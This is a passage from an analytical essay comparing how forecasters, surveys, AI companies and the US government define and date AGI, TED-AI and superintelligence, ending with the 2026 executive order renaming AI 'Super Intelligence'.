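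These problems may explain why the two medians have moved so differently. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was December 2026 in December 2024, October 2027 in October 2025, and June 2028 in a listing from the first half of 2026, before it came back to September 2027. So the date moved a year and a half later over about the same length of time, even though AI improved enormously. Meanwhile, the median for the first general AI moved earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 in mid-2026. It is hard to see why forecasters would become more optimistic about the harder tests and less optimistic about the easier ones, unless many of them were thinking about an Atari game and the judgment of administrators.

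Metaculus forecasters also predict how long after "(weak) AGI" the first superintelligent AI will appear, and their median in mid-2026 was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak AGI date of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the "first general AI". Medians don't strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the first general AI. But the order would make sense if forecasters thought that a machine could surpass human thinking before it could assemble a model Ferrari, as the "first general AI" question requires. Some of them have probably never read the criteria and are forecasting whatever they mean by AGI.

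### Surveys of experts

Surveys can define AGI more broadly than a set of four tests, because respondents only have to imagine the threshold. They are then very sensitive to wording. The best-known example is now history: a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, carried out in 2023. They asked 2,778 AI researchers about one of two milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** Machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
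- **Full automation of labor:** For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. Both milestones concerned feasibility, so slow adoption and laws that protect jobs don't explain the difference.

A gap of 69 years is very hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of fitting the others together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers were also assigned to the two questions at random, so the groups probably didn't hold very different views about AI.

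The wording probably led respondents to imagine different things. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, like a benchmark problem, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon or a school principal. Grace and colleagues also had people think about particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, before asking them about all occupations. Whatever the cause, someone who quoted only one of the two dates could have made the same researchers look either excited about AI or unimpressed by it. Neither date is a good guide to what researchers believe at the end of 2026.

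A more recent survey uses a much more detailed definition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have especially good records in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May 2026. In it, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

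- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The definition compares models with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people work faster with the help of AI. An unreleased model doesn't count, and neither does one that beats 90 percent of lawyers, accountants and programmers but not 90 percent of translators.

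Because nobody is going to test a system in every occupation, LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that a system meets the definition. This is practical and doesn't require waiting for a system to pass a video game test. But it makes the date depend partly on the panelists' judgment, and they may interpret "outperform" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute itself paraphrases its definition loosely. A footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher level than the 90th percentile.

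The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would recognize AGI before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

People usually quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which is that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is only 80 percent, the year by which AGI is more likely than not is later than 2050. It is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Drawing a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that year at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that omitting the condition can shift the forecast by about seven years.

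The panel's dates may be too late. The panel also forecast the *time horizon* of AI models, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to have a horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 percent success. METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed.

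The panel isn't unusual in this respect. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But doing software tasks that take a few hours is still far from doing every non-physical occupation, so a forecaster who was too pessimistic about the software could still be right about the occupations.

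The options in a survey can also influence the answers. In an earlier LEAP question, panelists considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. A critic argues in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) that even the slow scenario described AGI or something close to it, so people who expected less had no option that matched their view. The 2026 question about AGI is better in this respect because a skeptic can give a low probability.

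### The AI Futures Project: from one field to all of them

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts a sequence of milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** Roughly, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
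- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI matches or beats the top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence (ASI):** AI is much better than the best humans at those same tasks.

The main change from AC to TED-AI is in breadth, which grows from software engineering to AI research and then to nearly everything people do with their minds. A system could qualify as an Automated Coder even if it were terrible at running a school. ASI has the same breadth as TED-AI but a higher level of ability. The project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, so its dates for AC are not dates for AGI.

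The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Time horizons had been growing faster than they expected, so Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

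Forecasts based on time horizons have to assume how long a horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and part of Kokotajlo's change came from lowering that assumption. Kokotajlo had thought an AC would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but cut this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The definition of AC stayed the same, but the measurable threshold that stood in for it became easier to reach. Lifland's figure was 125 years, and using it in place of Kokotajlo's would delay AC by 14 months in the AI Futures Project's model. In a comment under the project's post, Lifland suggests that they disagree about how reliable the AI has to be and how to count tasks that many people work on in parallel.

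By August the group had added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 for AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help at all. The time until AC is then

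$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

where $d$ is the doubling time, $u_{AC}$ the uplift at AC and $u_0$ the uplift today. With Kokotajlo's numbers, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows very well. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4. The formula gives AC in spring 2029 if the uplift in August 2026 was 1.2, and in fall 2027 if it was 4. The threshold matters less. Doubling it from 20 to 40 adds only about five months, because with steady exponential growth the uplift needs roughly one more doubling to reach it.

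The forecasters assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible. They combined three methods, adjusted for what their model left out, and gave the following dates for AC.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | Median | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

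Their medians are about two years apart, but their late dates differ by forty years. Quoting only the medians leaves out Lifland's estimate of a one-in-ten chance that full-speed AI development won't produce an Automated Coder before 2070.

All three forecasters soon came to expect faster progress. METR estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given SAR only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

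The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research, and doesn't show that an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to a system that dominates every other field, where useful data may be harder to collect. This objection is a good reason to treat the SAR date as better supported than the TED-AI date.

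### Are these milestones too vague?

Readers of the April update criticized both the lay-off test and the words "virtually all". One pointed out that no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI. There is also a wide range between a company that would collapse without its engineers and one that has already dismissed them because they weren't worth their salaries. A company at the far end would clearly meet the test, but the milestone is supposed to mark the point where a company would first choose its AI over its engineers. A member of the AI Futures Project conceded these weaknesses, asked for a better idea and said the alternatives the group had considered all seemed worse. Another reader proposed comparing a company's spending on AI with its spending on engineers' salaries. That would be easier to check, although a change in AI prices could move the date even if AI's abilities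 stayed the same.

The project's descriptions of AC also differ. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as "full automation of coding", which sounds stricter than the lay-off test. If AI could do 95 percent of a company's programming at enormous speed but couldn't do the rest, the company might still prefer to keep the AI and lose the engineers, even though coding wasn't fully automated.

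Asking about smaller sacrifices makes the lay-off test less hypothetical. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount. That is well short of everyone, but the alternative was an older AI model, whereas in the lay-off test it is no AI at all. Companies could repeat the question every few months, with no AI as the alternative, and watch the answer approach 100 percent.

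A reader called the TED-AI definition "useless" unless someone says how much "virtually all" covers. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where 99 percent is much harder to reach than 98 because the energy required approaches infinity. The comments contain no reply from the project. That criticism goes too far, because the vagueness matters little if AI goes from 95 percent of cognitive tasks to 99 percent within a few months. But if the last few percent take ten years, two people could agree about everything AI can do and still date TED-AI a decade apart. The LEAP definition avoids this problem by setting a figure of 90 percent, which is arbitrary but gives panelists something definite to vote on.

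The project also varies its wording. In April it described a TED-AI as "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November Lifland and colleagues described it as better than top experts, and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. These are probably informal descriptions of the same idea, but an AI that only equals the best experts would fit the April wording and not the November one.

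Differences in definition can't explain the biggest disagreement between the forecasts. TED-AI has to match top experts, while AGI in the LEAP survey only has to beat the 90th percentile on 90 percent of tasks. TED-AI looks at least as hard to achieve, yet the AI Futures Project thinks it may well arrive before 2028, and the LEAP experts' median for AGI is 2050. Some of the gap comes from other conditions, since LEAP requires a commercial product at a limited price and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development down. The LEAP survey also took place half a year earlier, before METR's report. But these differences are unlikely to account for more than twenty years, so the two groups seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve.

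### Transformative AI

Some forecasters avoid comparing AI with people. They forecast *transformative AI*, which Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. This definition doesn't list tasks the AI must perform, so a system that was brilliant at science but hopeless at everything else could qualify, while an AGI that governments kept locked in a laboratory would not.

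This makes the term useful to people who mainly care about AI's effects on society, but forecasts that use it also depend on laws, investment and how quickly people adopt new technology. Such a change is also hard to recognize while it is happening. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median of about 2040, though that estimate is now old.

More recently, the LEAP panel forecast where AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technological impact devised by the statistician Nate Silver. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity), 24 percent for level 9 (a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture) and 11 percent for level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans).

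That adds up to a 35 percent chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's. The same experts' answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance that it will arrive by 2039 (a quarter of 80 percent). The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform the world before it can outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation.

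Mowshowitz lists other events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the point when AI has taken over AI research, the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. According to Mowshowitz, people now usually mean the time until some form of superintelligence. A date given for "AGI" in such conversations may therefore have little to do with the thresholds on Metaculus or in the LEAP survey.

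The table compares the main thresholds. The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the dates for AC, SAR and TED-AI assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Term | Breadth required | Level required | Human comparison group | Latest median or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Four tests, one system | A set score or result on each test | Typical college-educated people | September 2027 (mid-2026) |
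| First general AI (Metaculus) | Four harder tests, including robotics | A set score or result on each test | At least some people | November 2030 (mid-2026) |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Every task | Better and cheaper | Human workers | 2047 (2023) |
| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Better and cheaper | Human workers | 2116 (2023) |
| AGI (LEAP) | 90 percent of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation | Above the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost | Professionals in 2025 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (spring 2026) |
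| AC | Software engineering | Worth more to the company than all its engineers | An AI company's own engineers | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (August 2026) |
| SAR | AI research | Worth more than a top human team without AI | The world's best researchers | Probably 2027 (November 2026) |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good | Top experts in each field | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 (November 2026) |
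| ASI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Much better | The best humans | 28 months after weak AGI, on Metaculus's separate question (mid-2026) |
| Transformative AI | None | None; the threshold is the effect on the world | None | About 2040 (Cotra, 2022) |

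## What do industry leaders mean by AGI and superintelligence?

Company leaders use "AGI" and "superintelligence" to describe a company's mission, decide when a contract changes, name products and stay on good terms with governments. They seldom need a definition that could settle a forecasting question. How broad and capable a system must be to qualify often depends on why the leader is using the term.

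### OpenAI and Microsoft

In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term. This definition covers paid physical work, such as surgery, farming and plumbing, as well as cognitive tasks, but leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. The charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, though the natural reading is the people who now do the work. "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs constant supervision, however good its output.

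"Most" is the hardest word to interpret. In an economy with three programmers who earn $200,000 each and seven care workers who earn $40,000 each, an AI that outperformed only the programmers would cover 68 percent of the work by value but 30 percent by number of workers. If it then did the programming for a tenth of the price, programming would account for only 18 percent of the economy's value. By that measure, the AI would no longer outperform humans at most work, although it had become no worse. LEAP, the expert survey, partly avoids this kind of problem by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025.

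OpenAI wanted the definition for its mission to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. In its charter, it also promises to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A rough definition is good enough for a statement of intent like this, but OpenAI also used it in a contract, where it is much less suitable.

Microsoft, OpenAI's most important early investor, received a license that covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. A lot of money could depend on that decision, because it could free OpenAI from obligations to its biggest partner, and the definition of AGI was too vague for Microsoft to challenge the decision easily. In a 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's license therefore shouldn't cover it. Few AI researchers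 would have agreed that GPT-4 was AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. METR lists this among definitions that "focus on economic effects rather than capabilities". A financial test is easier to apply than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it requires neither breadth nor any particular level of ability. A narrow system that designed extremely profitable drugs could pass, and a general system that OpenAI gave away might earn nothing. People can also disagree about what a system *could* earn.

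In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The declaration also mattered less than before, since Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models developed after AGI. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, however, would last until the panel confirmed AGI. The announcement gave no definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

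Another revision in 2026 replaced the trigger, which relied on a concept the companies couldn't define, with a date. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. A formal declaration of AGI, which would have needed the panel's approval under the October 2025 agreement, no longer has any contractual effect. When reporters asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that September whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted by Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was promoting a new model at the time as the possible start of an "AGI era".

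Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has become less attached to the term AGI. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and expected people to disagree even about the year it arrived. More recently, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙) reports, he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was "very close" and that he thought GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. Around the start of September 2026, he reportedly told another podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term". The exact wording is uncertain because the quotation comes from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that lists a Guardian article among its sources.

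Altman could hold all these views at once, because someone who expects AI to do most valuable work soon can still think that arguing about the label is a waste of time. But if a term is irrelevant, saying that AI is near its threshold tells people very little. Altman would be clearer if he named the work he expects AI to do.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed an economic test of a different kind. In a February 2025 interview he dismissed companies' own declarations of AGI and said the real benchmark was 10 percent annual growth in the world economy. At that rate the economy doubles in a little over seven years, compared with more than 23 at the roughly 3 percent of recent decades. Like transformative AI, Nadella's test concerns effects on the world. That doesn't make it a bad test, but Nadella had good reason to prefer a demanding one, because Microsoft at the time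 stood to lose rights if OpenAI reached AGI.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. He reasons that the brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so a system that can do everything the brain can do is the safest to call general. A system that excelled at every cognitive ability but one would not meet his definition, but it could meet OpenAI's if most valuable work didn't require the missing ability.

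Hassabis's definition also requires a high level of ability. In interviews he has asked whether an AI that knew only what Einstein knew could come up with general relativity, and whether it could invent a game as good as Go, not just play one. Almost no humans could do either, so he is comparing AI with the best that human brains have achieved, which is far beyond the median adult.

Other people at Google DeepMind use lower thresholds, such as Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" and the median-human standard of Genewein and colleagues. Legg's "full AGI" is closest to what Hassabis means. A statement that "Google DeepMind expects AGI" by some year is therefore incomplete without the name of the person who made the forecast.

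Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he calls AGI imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype, and writes about "powerful AI". He describes a system with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
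- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

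Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay is about what AI could do for health, poverty and other problems, which explains the list. Someone who wants to know how fast AI could cure diseases needs to know how many copies are running and whether they can direct experiments, which a percentile or test score wouldn't show. The number of copies depends on how many chips the owner has, so Amodei's definition of powerful AI is partly about infrastructure.

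One can check Amodei's list item by item. One of his examples is proving unsolved theorems, and by late 2026 AI had proved theorems that had been open for decades. Another, writing extremely good novels, is harder to judge. "Most relevant fields" is as vague as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", but the list makes it much easier to see what two people disagree about.

Other leaders' definitions of AGI fall almost anywhere between these. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI would arrive within five years if it meant doing perhaps 8 percent better than most people on a set of tests. Whether a system met that definition would depend on which tests were chosen. A month later Musk described AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, which is closer to what most forecasters call superintelligence.

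### Personal superintelligence

Meta has used "superintelligence" since June 2025, when it named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. On an earnings call the following month, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defined the term as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. His open letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published at about the same time, describes something that sounds much more modest. Everyone would have an AI that knows them well and helps them achieve their goals, create things and be better friends, perhaps through smart glasses.

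"Personal" could refer to who controls the system. Zuckerberg contrasts his plan with those of companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. On this reading, a personal superintelligence would be as capable as any other, but each user would decide what to do with it. But the letter doesn't specify how capable the system must be, and an assistant could help people write, plan and remember birthdays without surpassing them in every way. Meta could therefore sell a product it calls personal superintelligence long before it built superintelligence as Zuckerberg defined it for investors.

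Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, uses "superintelligence" in its strict sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning in which Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence that was "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Zuckerberg probably means something different when he applies the word to personal assistants, since Meta would otherwise be planning to give everyone a system that its own chief AI officer doubts people could control.

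### Medical superintelligence

Microsoft limits the word "superintelligence" to a particular field. Since June 2025 it has described MAI-DxO as part of its path to "medical superintelligence". MAI-DxO is a harness that makes a general language model work like a panel of doctors. In the version Microsoft described that year, the model played five roles: keeping a list of possible diagnoses, choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis, tracking costs and checking for mistakes.

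The latest evidence is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). In the study, MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. This is harder than answering an exam question that contains all the relevant facts, because the doctor or system has to work out which facts to look for.

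Microsoft AI reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80 percent for MAI-DxO and 47 percent for the physicians. MAI-DxO has a very large lead even though this comparison is fairer to physicians than Microsoft's 2025 test, which unfairly had them work without books, search engines or colleagues. In that test, physicians averaged 20 percent on New England Journal of Medicine cases.

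The results on typical cases are in some ways more important, because hospitals see far more ordinary emergencies than medical mysteries, and a system that excelled only at rare diseases might do badly with common ones. MAI-DxO did about equally well on both sets. Its lead over the physicians fell from 47 percentage points to 33 on the typical cases, mainly because the physicians did better on them.

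This superiority is limited to one part of medicine. The study tested diagnosis in simulated cases, which return the information a doctor asks for in a usable form. It didn't test whether MAI-DxO could notice that a patient was hiding something, perform an operation or persuade someone to take their medication, nor did it test work outside medicine, such as teaching or accounting. The general model inside the harness may be able to do some of those things, but a high score in diagnosis is no evidence that it can.

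MAI-DxO's level of ability is also lower than "superintelligence" implies. It outperformed generalists on average, but some physicians may still do better. A generalist with a baffling patient would call a specialist, so the best human performance on very hard cases is probably well above the generalists' score. To show that the system is superhuman, Microsoft would have to compare it with the best diagnosticians in each specialty, preferably working in teams.

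The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, accepted its use for a single field, as in "engineering superintelligence", as long as the speaker states the limitation. But he required such a system to vastly outperform the best human minds in engineering. "Medical superintelligence" states the limitation, but the Science study doesn't show that MAI-DxO vastly outperforms the best human minds in medicine.

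Microsoft has reasons to prefer a narrow version of superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued for systems that focus on particular problems and stay within limits, because they would be easier to control than a highly autonomous AI with unlimited scope. This is a serious safety argument, but Microsoft was also using the phrase "medical superintelligence" before October 2025, when its agreement with OpenAI first allowed it to pursue AGI independently. A goal limited to medicine fitted the earlier terms better than a general one, although there is no direct evidence that those terms influenced the name.

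### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. The stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Trump's own explanation was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

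The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Giella quotes that definition, which covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. That includes spam filters and Helen Toner's other examples of narrow AI. The government now uses "superintelligence" with no minimum level or breadth of capability, whereas forecasters use it as their most demanding term.

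In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out that statutes, state laws and contracts still use "AI", so organizations will have to manage two vocabularies that often refer to the same systems. Dickey adds that agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition for Congress to consider. In early December, Giella was still giving the borrowed definition.

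Agencies have changed their wording unevenly. The State Department extended the rule to emails, speeches and official titles but kept "AI" in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but six of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their names. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the government's AI portal used "AI" 45 times and "Super Intelligence" not at all on October 2, but by October 29 it had been renamed SI.gov and no longer used "AI".

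The government also applies the new name to programs that predate it. On its renamed portal, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it describes a science program from November 2025 as the nation's "flagship SI-for-Science initiative". Someone who finds such a page in a few years could easily conclude that the United States had a superintelligence program in 2025, or that officials believed they had already built superintelligence.

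Some politicians have resisted the change in terminology. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". That usage would at least preserve the difference between a superintelligent system and an ordinary one.

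Companies have mostly been more accommodating. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", although Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that they did not explicitly agree to rename AI. Musk said he would change the name of SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Huang, who had already begun to call data centers "superintelligence factories", corrected himself when he said "AI" at the White House. Salesforce renamed its AIforce product SIforce, and Nadella used "Super Intelligence" four times in a 500-word post that didn't contain "AI", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *SIgh*. Zuckerberg and Musk also switched from "AI" to the new term on their companies' next earnings calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*.

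In a YouGov poll from the week of the order, 53 percent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence", as Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*. Trump had held his own poll on social media, in which "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. That poll offered only "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", so it doesn't show whether his followers wanted to replace "artificial intelligence".

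David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objects that "superintelligence" already refers to AI that is vastly superhuman and therefore very hard or impossible to control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, and the definition would determine what the ban covers. A ban using the usual definition would stop companies from building certain future systems, while one using the executive order's definition would prohibit spam filters.

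The table shows how little the main uses have in common.

| Speaker | Term | Breadth | Level | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Company mission |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, reported 2023 terms | AGI | None | None; able to earn about $100 billion in profits | Limiting Microsoft's rights |
| Nadella | AGI | None | None; world growth of 10 percent a year | Judging AI by its economic effects |
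| Hassabis | AGI | All human cognitive capabilities | Up to the best human achievements | Research goal |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Most relevant fields | Above a Nobel Prize winner | Predicting effects on society |
| Zuckerberg's letter | Personal superintelligence | Whatever helps the user | Not stated | Product strategy |
| Wang | Superintelligence | Every field | Far above humans | Warning about loss of control |
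| Microsoft AI | Medical superintelligence | Medicine | So far, above generalist physicians at diagnosis | Research program |
| US government | Super Intelligence | Any AI | None | New name for AI |

### Why is the usage so loose?

A vague term like "AGI" is useful to a company that needs investors, since each of them can imagine the version they find most exciting, but companies can raise money without it. Many people suspect that companies use grand terms for fundraising. The psychologist Alison Gopnik called AGI "a very good marketing slogan" in 2024, and Altman now seems to half agree. Anthropic, however, has raised tens of billions of dollars while Amodei has avoided "AGI" and published a list of specific abilities. Meta pays for much of its AI work with advertising revenue, so the name of its laboratory may have had more to do with recruiting researchers, whom it was offering enormous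 salaries in the summer of 2025.

The AGI clause gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests, which pushed them toward tests that someone could apply, first a profit figure, then a panel, then a date. The end of the clause explains the later loose use of the term better than the clause itself does, because OpenAI's leaders can now speak of an AGI era, or dismiss the term, without affecting what the company owes Microsoft.

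There is a very strong case that politics explains the use of "Super Intelligence", but only a weak one for earlier terms. Trump has called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and Siegler describes the new term as a test of loyalty. Company representatives gave Lawler a similar but milder account. Some planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the government, and others didn't expect it to catch on elsewhere. People who change their terms to suit their audience have probably not changed their minds about the technology. But politics can't explain why Meta chose "superintelligence" more than a year before the order, or why AGI has had so many definitions for so long.

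Real uncertainty about the concept is probably the most important reason for the confusion over AGI. Researchers with nothing to sell disagree about what AGI means, and so do colleagues within Google DeepMind who would all benefit from the same publicity. Models' uneven abilities make the problem worse, because one model can meet some reasonable definitions and not others. But uncertainty is a poor excuse for changing the meaning from one audience to the next. Zuckerberg gave investors a clear definition, so he could have told the readers of his letter whether he was promising the same thing.

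### Where leaders are stricter than forecasters

Hassabis and Amodei set higher standards than many forecasters do. A system could assemble the model Ferrari and pass the other tests for Metaculus's "first general AI" without having all the human cognitive capabilities that Hassabis requires. It could also meet LEAP's definition, which exempts a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and still fail Hassabis's test because it couldn't do one of the exempted tasks. LEAP's 90th-percentile level is also lower than Hassabis's standard, since far fewer than one professional in ten could have discovered general relativity.

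Amodei's powerful AI is closer to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI. His definition requires somewhat less breadth, since "most relevant fields" can leave out more than "virtually all". But it also requires speed and millions of copies, so a single slow TED-AI would not qualify.

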